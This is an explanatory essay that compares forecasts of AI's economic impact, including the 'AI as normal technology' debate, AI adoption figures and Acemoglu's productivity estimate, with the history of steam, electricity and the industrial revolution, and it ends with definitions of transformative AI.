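Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, applied this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and argue that people can and should stay in control of it.

Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI eventually to automate most of today's cognitive work. They are arguing against people who treat AI as something like a separate species. One forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that the advanced systems they foresee come close to AGI, which nobody would ordinarily call normal. This is a fair complaint about the title, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI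 as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better one, though it would have distinguished their view less.

Their argument starts by dividing the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the product. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through society, along with the changes in organisations, habits and laws that the technology requires. Narayanan gives an example from programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to build simple apps, while full adaptation might mean software made for each person.

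If the stages are separate, rapid progress in one may not speed up the next. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, measure only progress in methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Lawyers also have to prepare filings, which have no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the tasks that would change a profession most are generally the hardest to test, and that benchmarks therefore make AI look more useful than it is.

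Each stage also has its own limit on how fast it can move. Safety is one such limit, and it is strictest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of the systems used simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

The medical software company Epic shows why institutions are cautious. Its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

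Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars gather better data and the data improve the cars, but it took them over two decades because they could not run bad versions on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI needs to learn from experiments on people or from experience that nobody has written down.

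The last limit is how fast organisations change, and for this they rely on David's account of the factories. A company that adds AI to its existing routines may be like the factory owner who bought a motor and kept the shafts. They also expect people to move to other work as machines take over particular tasks. Automated work becomes cheap, so the tasks that still need people account for more of the value. On this view, even automating everything people do today, one task at a time, would not make human labour superfluous.

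This forecast is also partly a recommendation, as the paper acknowledges. It says that governments "can and must" regulate dangerous uses, and its forecast relies on such rules to slow diffusion. A government that feared falling behind a rival could drop the rules, and the evidence about electricity cannot show whether it would.

### Whether AI could do its own adopting

The stages are most distinct when a technology has to be turned into a different product for each use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more general methods reduce this work, since a language model made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of their paper, raises the stronger possibility that an AI that became superhuman at coding would acquire general skills, such as planning and staying on task, that let it move quickly into other areas with little further feedback. If so,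 it would not need twenty years of real-world experience in every industry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended this to adoption in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents and uses its software. Firms find today's chatbots awkward to fit into their work, but they already know how to hire people. He predicted many would skip the slow integration of weaker systems, so the economic effects would arrive suddenly. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could redesign the factory around itself by planning the new layout, writing the software and training the employees.

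*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI comes to automate AI research, also expects capability to overcome the other obstacles. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A central point of disagreement was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI, which he was surprised they had hardly discussed. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They added that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

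Their best example of an external limit is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. More intelligence would help to design a replacement, but people would still have to agree on it, pay for it and switch over without stopping flights. In law, faster drafting may only allow each side to produce more documents for the other to answer. They also argue that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most jobs, so regulation is often what slows the rest.

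These examples are convincing for institutions that have no competitors, but less so for ordinary firms, because an industry can change without its existing firms changing. Devine found that some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s, long after most American manufacturers had abandoned them. A new firm could organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to adapt. Starting a rival factory in 1910 took land, machinery and several years, while starting a rival accountancy or software business would take far less. The claim that AI can carry out its own adoption is therefore strongest for office work in lightly regulated markets and weak for hospitals, courts and power grids.

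### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, several of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted from conversations with both sides and Asterisk published that November.

Its main agreement is that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", but will not be one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Strong AGI here means something like "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do almost everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. This is a much higher standard than most company definitions of AGI.

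They argue that when weaker AI systems take over a task, the people who did it can move to other work, and progress slows wherever a human is still necessary. Automating part of AI research, for example, moves the bottleneck to another part. Strong AGI would also be better than people at switching to the new tasks, so people could no longer adjust by moving to other work. Electricity did not cause this problem because it could not do the jobs it created.

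AI 2027 adds the qualification that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI if it matches the best people in many jobs well before it does so in nearly all of them.

The two sides still disagree about how likely strong AGI is and how anyone would build it. When the essay appeared, three of the AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In their view, a laboratory cannot produce strong AGI by making language models larger, because a system becomes that capable only through long experience of the world it works in.

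Higher test scores will not settle the disagreement, because both sides expected them. The Asterisk article said it was possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including all three versions of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Progress has been at least that fast. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, whereas the best score when the test launched in March was below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a result like this is little evidence of whether the same system could replace a software engineer. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between tests and useful work, but treats it as smaller.

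Reliability at mundane tasks would be a more informative test. None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They compared AI with a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not send a customer to London instead of Paris. Businesses that cannot tolerate such errors have to check the AI's work, which uses up some of the time it saves.

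All of them, including the two authors whom readers often take for sceptics, also agreed that AI will be at least as big as the internet.

### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on data from August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it only occasionally, so it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. The study they cite estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to a 25% gain for each hour of use. The personal computer had reached only 20% of adults three years after its launch, but a computer cost far more than a free account, and its buyers may have used it for many more hours.

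In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months, the figure Jassy later cited, show AI spreading at record speed. The usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends have joined, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, initially grew as quickly as ChatGPT and then became "something of a dud". Narayanan and Kapoor added that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year, and took this as a sign that growth had slowed.

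ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). The case for slow adoption looks weak judged by the number of users, but stronger judged by how much they use it. They sent about 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each, and more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Personal uses, such as asking for a recipe, add to the user count without changing how firms operate.

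Use of the more advanced features was lower still. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence of how slowly habits change, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The obstacle was an unhelpful menu, and OpenAI removed it with one release. Some other delays in adoption may be as easy to fix, although a hospital is much harder to change than a menu.

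AI adoption can feel faster than it is, probably because new features reach everyone on the same day and people must keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to. People who came to the internet in the 1990s waited for computers to become affordable, practised at work or at a friend's house, and then put up with slow connections and few websites. They learned to use the internet while it was being built.

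The best regular figures on business use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use it. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. The Bureau then broadened the question to AI used in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share rose at once to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series overstates how fast adoption grew.

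On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in some part of their business by about 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's launch. Electric motors took nearly 40 years to supply half of factory power. The comparison exaggerates how much faster AI is spreading, since a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts advertisements with it, while the figure for motors measures their share of factory power.

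Software is where AI should show its effects first, because programmers took it up early and can adopt new tools without anyone's permission. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that releases of finished software rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan (September 2026) described the research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

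A bottleneck could produce this pattern. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%. Coding then takes 13% of the original total time, while the rest of the work (design, testing and deciding what to build) still takes 64%. The whole job takes 77% as long as before, which allows about 30% more releases. The flat downloads suggest a different limit, since people have only so much time for new software, however quickly programmers can make it.

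A 30% rise in finished products would still be a very large gain if it spread to the whole economy. The figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why gains shrink before they reach the customer, but fit less well with the claim that diffusion must take decades. The share of firms using AI is already growing by several percentage points a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, is the best-known forecaster of modest effects from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

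The estimate is a short multiplication. The gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's work that AI affects, multiplied by the average saving in cost on that work. Acemoglu filled in the numbers from other researchers' studies:

1. AI could perform or assist with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves about 4.6% of all tasks.
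3. Experiments with writers, customer service agents and others suggested an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

He then lowered the figure to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments had tested easy tasks with clear measures of success, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context. He estimated that GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, by about 1% over the decade, because firms would also invest in AI equipment.

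Acemoglu's forecast puts AI's impact well below the internet's, although people often describe it as a forecast that the two will be about equally big. Crafts found that productivity gains in making computers and chips added 0.17 percentage points a year in 1974–90, more than twice what Acemoglu expects from AI throughout the economy. With the equipment included, information technology added 0.69 points a year, compared with about 0.1 for AI on Acemoglu's figures. However, his forecast covers the first ten years of widespread use, and electricity's contribution would also have been very low over its first ten.

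Critics have mostly disputed Acemoglu's inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), kept his formula but read the evidence on each input differently. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range, and their median is ten times as high. A gain the size of their median would make AI about as important for growth as computers were before the internet.

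The second input seems the most doubtful. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system, such as a camera that inspects loaves in a bakery. A firm that wants help with writing or coding can buy a subscription instead. The third input is out of date, since the experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. But simply putting in larger savings could overstate the gains, because in the software study most of the increase in coding activity never reached the finished product.

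Even if firms used AI for every exposed task and halved the labour cost of each, productivity would rise by only about 5% over ten years. That is half a percentage point a year, roughly what electricity added annually between 1899 and 1929. For a much larger gain, AI would have to affect far more than a fifth of tasks, or do something other than make existing tasks cheaper.

AI might speed up invention. The IMF article calls it "itself a new method of invention", and a list of today's tasks leaves out any drug or material that nobody could have discovered without it. Acemoglu recognised this possibility but thought it unlikely to matter much within ten years, because new discoveries must also be tested, manufactured and sold. His formula also holds only for small changes to an economy that otherwise works as before. It could not be used to forecast the effects of strong AGI, which could do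 nearly all of the tasks in the economy rather than just the fifth he counted.

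## What the industrial revolution changed, and how fast

People who find the internet or electricity too small a comparison for AI usually compare it to the industrial revolution, which Karnofsky also uses to define transformative AI. Together with the growth that followed, the industrial revolution probably changed how people live more than any other event in recorded history. But the change was slow. British output per worker grew by less than half a percent a year while the famous inventions were appearing, and most of the world's gains in income and health came more than a century after James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769.

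### Six measures of well-being

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser asked how much human well-being differed before and after industrialisation, and whether any other event in recorded history had made a comparable difference. The study grew out of his research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but he published it as a personal project.

Muehlhauser looked for measures with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. He found none for happiness or the quality of people's social lives, and settled on six other measures. The income figures came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and those for energy and military power from the historian Ian Morris. The life expectancy and poverty figures came from compilations by the economist Max Roser, and those for democracy from the Polity IV database.

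| Measure | What it stands for | Basis for the years before 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years, after historians' general view |
| GDP per person | Economic well-being | DeLong's calculations from population growth |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | A gradually changing line, since estimates begin in 1820 |
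| Energy used per person, including food | Power to get things done | Morris's estimates for the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Technological power | Morris's estimates for the same regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Zero, since Polity IV begins in 1800 |

Muehlhauser included war-making capacity among his measures of well-being as a stand-in for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

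All six measures improved sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it had risen by about 36. By comparison, a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy. Muehlhauser found no other event with a remotely similar effect. Even the Black Death, which by his estimate killed nearly 10% of the world's people, didn't lastingly change the trends. The strongest other candidate was the adoption of farming, but that happened before written records, and he had too little data to judge it. His study therefore doesn't show that industrialisation changed more than farming did.

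Muehlhauser describes the results as his own guesses. He assumes that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the improvements, but calls this "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". He also drew the pre-1800 part of three of the six lines himself, so it is unsurprising that those three hardly change before then. The gains since 1800 are much more certain, because governments have counted births, deaths and incomes for most of that time.

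These gains took a long time to reach most people. Muehlhauser quotes Roser saying that world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, to almost 70. It must have been below 35 in 1900, so at most about 5 of the 36 years gained came before then.

### How fast incomes grew

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (DeLong, 1998) gives preferred estimates of world GDP per person in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. By these estimates, GDP per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

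The table converts these levels into average yearly growth, rounding his figure for 1800 from 195 to 200. The last two columns use a second series from the same paper, which leaves out an adjustment for new kinds of goods.

| Period | GDP per person, preferred series | Growth a year | GDP per person, without the adjustment | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 178 to 200 | 0.2% | 662 to 722 | 0.2% |
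| 1800–1850 | 200 to 300 | 0.8% | 722 to 788 | 0.2% |
| 1850–1900 | 300 to 679 | 1.6% | 788 to 1,263 | 0.9% |
| 1900–2000 | 679 to 6,539 | 2.3% | 1,263 to 6,103 | 1.6% |

The largest change on record was slow from year to year. At 0.8% a year, income takes almost 90 years to double, which is longer than most people lived. Even at the twentieth century's rate of 2.3%, doubling takes 30 years. The total change was so large because growth continued for two centuries.

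DeLong made the adjustment because ordinary GDP figures miss much of the benefit of new inventions. He wrote that he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could buy nothing invented after 1800. He estimated that about three quarters of the world's spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since then by four, a choice he called "somewhat arbitrary".

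The adjustment affects both the timing and the size of the change. In his table it adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in every year after 1800 and nothing before, although people had invented new goods earlier too, such as spectacles and printed books. Much of the sudden acceleration at 1800 therefore comes from the method. Without the adjustment, growth is the same in the half-centuries before and after 1800 and speeds up only after 1850. The total rise by 2000 is about eightfold, compared with 33-fold on the preferred series.

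Muehlhauser used the preferred series, but Newberry (2023) compared the available estimates in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and judged the unadjusted series the most accurate. An eightfold rise is still far larger than any earlier change in the record.

### Slow growth in Britain

Even in Britain, the first country to industrialise, growth was slow at first. *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, 2002) presents estimates by Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley that output per person grew by 0.21% a year between 1760 and 1801, the decades of the most famous inventions, then by 0.45% between 1801 and 1831 and 1.09% between 1831 and 1861. Crafts and Harley's work overturned the picture of a British "take-off" that historians had described in the 1960s.

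Total output grew faster, at 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831. But 0.8 percentage points of that came from a larger workforce and 0.6 from more capital, leaving only 0.3 for growth in total factor productivity.

Clark, an economic historian, compares Britain, where output per person grew by about 70% in the century after 1760, with Japan, where it grew about sevenfold in the thirty years after 1950. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, because Japan could import methods already developed elsewhere, while British inventors had to work them out. An economy adopting AI might be in Japan's position if the systems arrive ready to use, or in Britain's if firms first have to discover what to do with them.

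Growth was slow partly because the new methods affected so little of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851, while most services had hardly changed. Data published by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues in 2015 changed the details but not the conclusion. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), a survey of the research, describes a gradual acceleration. *The Sources of British Economic Growth Since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2021) puts the peaks of British productivity growth in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

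Some historians have concluded that "revolution" is the wrong word. Mokyr defends it in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, arguing that change was much faster than in the previous seventy years and that it lasted. People at the time could not know that it would last. In 1814 the merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote of his "wonder and astonishment" at the progress of British manufacturing, but some leading economists expected that progress to stop. Growth rates alone would have given a forecaster in 1815 little reason to disagree with them.

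### Steam power's contribution

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the industrial revolution, although it is the technology people most associate with the period. Crafts (2003) measured steam's contribution in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, using the growth accounting he also applied to electricity and computers.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker, percentage points a year |
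|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Cheaper power accounts for part of the 0.21 percentage points in the last row. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at constant prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saving of £3.9 comes to about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

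Watt's engine was too inefficient to replace water wheels in most places. It burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took high-pressure engines 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. High-pressure engines needed much better boilers, and engineers made faster progress after 1850, when physicists explained how heat does work. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, twice the delay for electricity. When steam's contribution to productivity peaked, railways supplied about two thirds of it.

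Even at that peak, steam added less each year than information technology did in 1974–90. The estimates leave out spillovers, which were probably tiny before 1850 because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Spillovers may have been substantial later, when better engines made it easier to concentrate production in large factories and steamships cut the cost of trade.

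### The lag in wages

British workers gained little from the early growth. Friedrich Engels complained in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found him broadly right. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

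Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce and very profitable. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to use the new methods fully, wages rose with output.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeated the comparison with newer data and found a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and real wages by 27%. Crafts also disagrees with Allen about who gained. Workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, such as food, while labour's share of national income depends on the prices of everything the country produces, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Using the prices of everything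 produced, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. The share going to profits still rose, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to under 9% in 1860.

Clark's wage series shows a larger rise, of 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though Allen and Crafts both see no good reason to prefer his data. Even that would be only about 0.6% a year, so none of the three believes the average worker's pay rose quickly.

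Some trades also fared very differently from the average. Hand-loom weavers prospered at first, because machines had made yarn cheap but nobody had yet mechanised weaving successfully. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. As power looms spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and the number of hand-loom weavers dropped from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The boom in a half-automated trade did not mean its workers were safe, and programmers and translators whose work AI now speeds up could be in a similar position.

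### Was the past really flat?

One objection to Muehlhauser's picture is that income per person doesn't reflect technical progress. In a farming society, better methods produced more food, so more children survived and each family had less land. Income then fell back towards its old level, but the population was larger. On DeLong's 1998 figures, population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 900 million in 1800, while income per person only doubled.

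DeLong himself now makes this objection. *The False Calm Before Steam* measures technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. If the population quadruples and average income stays the same, the index doubles. The square root is a compromise, because more people have to share the same land and resources but also do more work. DeLong doesn't insist on the square root, and asks whether anyone has a better idea.

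On this index, technology advanced by about 0.06% a year between 1000 BCE and 150 CE, 0.17% between 1500 and 1770, 0.33% between 1770 and 1870, and at least 2.1% since 1870. People had been improving their methods for thousands of years before steam power, but DeLong still places a sharp break in 1870. The index rose about 16-fold in the ten thousand years before then and 27-fold in the century and a half after.

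The break is much less distinct in total world output, which gives population growth its full weight. Growth in total output looks more like a long acceleration than a sudden rise after stagnation. On the unadjusted 1998 figures, it averaged about 0.1% a year from the year 1 to 1500, then 0.4% until 1800, 0.8% until 1850, 1.6% until 1900 and 3.0% until 2000.

Muehlhauser can reply that he was measuring well-being. A peasant in 1700 who ate no better than an ancestor in Roman times was not better off because the population had grown. His chart is a reasonable summary of how ordinary people lived, but it is a poor record of how technology developed.

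Wage growth in Britain also understates what industry achieved, because the population was growing quickly. It grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates from earlier patterns that the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Wages instead rose by 12%, which left them about 50% higher than those patterns implied.

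A second objection is that much of the early data is guesswork. Newberry found that historians had mostly estimated past populations by adjusting one another's figures. One widely used book's estimate for the period before 10,000 BCE is based partly on how densely gorillas live today. DeLong had already warned that agreement between these sources does "not mean that the estimates are correct—just that they are the same".

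The early income figures depend on these population figures. DeLong noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed the relationship also held earlier and used it to calculate incomes from population growth back to a million years ago. The economic historian Angus Maddison preferred to assume that income did not change at all before 1500. Neither method provides independent evidence that early incomes were flat. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) is more recent and uses 2021 prices, but it begins only in the year 1 and still draws on Maddison's work.

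This objection casts more doubt on the timing of the later rise than on its size. People need a minimum of food and shelter, so average income could not have stayed much below the lowest figure in DeLong's unadjusted series, 331 dollars in the year 1300. An eightfold rise from there in some earlier age would have brought income to about 2,800 dollars, a level the world first reached around 1960. Historians could hardly have missed a society that rich, but they could easily be wrong by decades about when growth sped up, or by a factor of two about incomes in 1500.

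### One technology or a whole transition

Comparing AI with the industrial revolution means comparing one technology with many. Clark writes that there was "no single, crucial innovation" behind the industrial revolution. He calculates each industry's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the industry's productivity growth by its share of the economy. Productivity in cotton grew by 2.6% a year between 1780 and 1860, and cotton's output was worth about 7% of GDP, so cotton added 0.18 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Cotton and wool together account for 48% of that growth. Without them, British productivity would still have grown by 0.30% a year, faster than in 1700–60, because shipping, canals, railways, iron and farming were also improving.

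An invention could also exist for a long time without much effect. Muehlhauser notes that Heron, an inventor in the ancient Greco-Roman world, built a working steam engine, but no industrial revolution followed. Historians disagree about what was missing. Mokyr describes schools of thought that emphasise competitive markets or the factory system more than machines.

If AI is one technology among many, steam is the fairer comparison, and steam never added much more than 0.4 percentage points a year to British growth. To match the whole industrial revolution, AI would have to speed up progress in many industries at once. Clark doubts that so many separate advances in eighteenth-century Britain were luck, and thinks people there must have been searching for improvements more actively or more successfully than before. AI that does research would be more like that search than like a steam engine.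 This is the best argument for comparing AI with the industrial revolution, and it depends on AI making discoveries across many fields as well as doing existing tasks more cheaply. Even then, the effects could be slow. The British search raised productivity by only about 0.3% a year in its first half-century, because inventions needed decades of refinement before they became profitable.

The comparison also depends on the period it covers. British output per worker rose by about 25% between 1770 and 1830. If AI repeated that at ten times the speed, output per worker would grow by less than 4% a year for six years. World income per person rose at least eightfold between 1800 and 2000. If AI repeated that ten times as fast, income per person would grow by about 11% a year for two decades. Nadella's 10% is therefore too high for the industrial revolution itself, but close to what Hassabis's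 "10x the speed" would require if he meant the whole two centuries.

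## Definitions of transformative AI

Transformative AI is the usual name for AI whose effects would be on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is ambiguous because "the industrial revolution" can refer to seventy years in Britain or to two centuries worldwide. Later writers have also used the term for smaller or faster changes, and for AI that could do most human work, whether or not anybody uses it. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 means little unless the forecaster specifies which definition they are using.

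### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained what his organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), meant by the term. By his general definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He accepted that this leaves a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

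1. AI systems that could, without human help, do everything human scientists do in developing another technology (or set of technologies) that people eventually and widely credit as the most significant driver of such a transition.
2. AI systems that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, for over half of the world's wages, or for both.
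3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition.

The description of research requires only that the AI could work alone. Karnofsky thought human scientists might still work alongside it to make faster progress. He specified unaided research to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

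The description about jobs contains two thresholds, one for jobs and one for wages, and AI could meet one without the other because pay is so unequal. Suppose 30 office workers earn $50,000 each and 70 farm workers earn $5,000 each. Software that could do all the office work would cover 30% of the jobs but 81% of the wages, so AI could fit this description without any robots.

Karnofsky also fixed the list of tasks at 2016, which avoids a problem that the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal find in similar tests in their Stanford white paper, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The share of human tasks that machines can do depends on what people do at the time, and people move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. The economists think machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Their example also shows, though, that people can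 lose most of their old tasks and still have jobs.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects because, as a grantmaker, he wanted to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. He asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history, such as farming and industry, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He thought most of the issues his organisation worked on could not compare with these.

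This approach let Karnofsky set aside the debate over whether a machine could have humanlike consciousness or emotions, and include AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it couldn't run a shop. Karnofsky included such systems partly because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. He also did so because his forecast relied on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying most of what human brains do.

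He thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the general one, but that neither strictly implied the other. AI that could do most jobs would meet the detailed definition as soon as it was ready, but it would not meet the general one if governments banned firms from using it. Conversely, AI might help scientists develop cheap fusion power and much better medicines that together changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. That AI would meet the general definition, but not the detailed one if it still needed the scientists' help and could not do most other jobs.

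### The "fourth industrial revolution"

Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* because, he said, most people who came across the general definition misunderstood it. He thought the mistake was understandable and came partly from talk of AI bringing about a "fourth industrial revolution". By the usual count, steam powered the first, electricity and mass production drove the second, and computers drove the third. A fourth revolution of that kind might be about as large as the arrival of computers, which is far smaller than what Open Philanthropy had in mind.

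Muehlhauser's six measures changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the scientific revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

However, these measures cannreally separate one industrial revolution from the next. Most of the gains came after 1900, when factories and homes were adopting electricity, so some of what Muehlhauser attributes to the first revolution belongs to the second. The measures reflect the size of the whole transition over two centuries. That seems to be the standard he wants AI to meet, and an AI that only matched steam power would not be transformative by that standard.

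### Definitions with a lower bar

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, deliberately defined transformative AI more broadly, as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He noted that other writers had used "transformative" for anything from the mundane reorganisation of an industry to changes on Karnofsky's scale, which Dafoe called "revolutionary impacts". He meant something in between and mentioned the nuclear revolution as one comparison.

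A broader term connects researchers with the many people who study AI's more ordinary effects, but Dafoe recognised that it may also distract them from the most important ones. He argued that this risk was worth accepting because someone who looks only for revolutions can miss the start of one. He wrote that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines "would not have looked revolutionary" to most people. Even inventors can misjudge their own field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two built their first aeroplane two years later.

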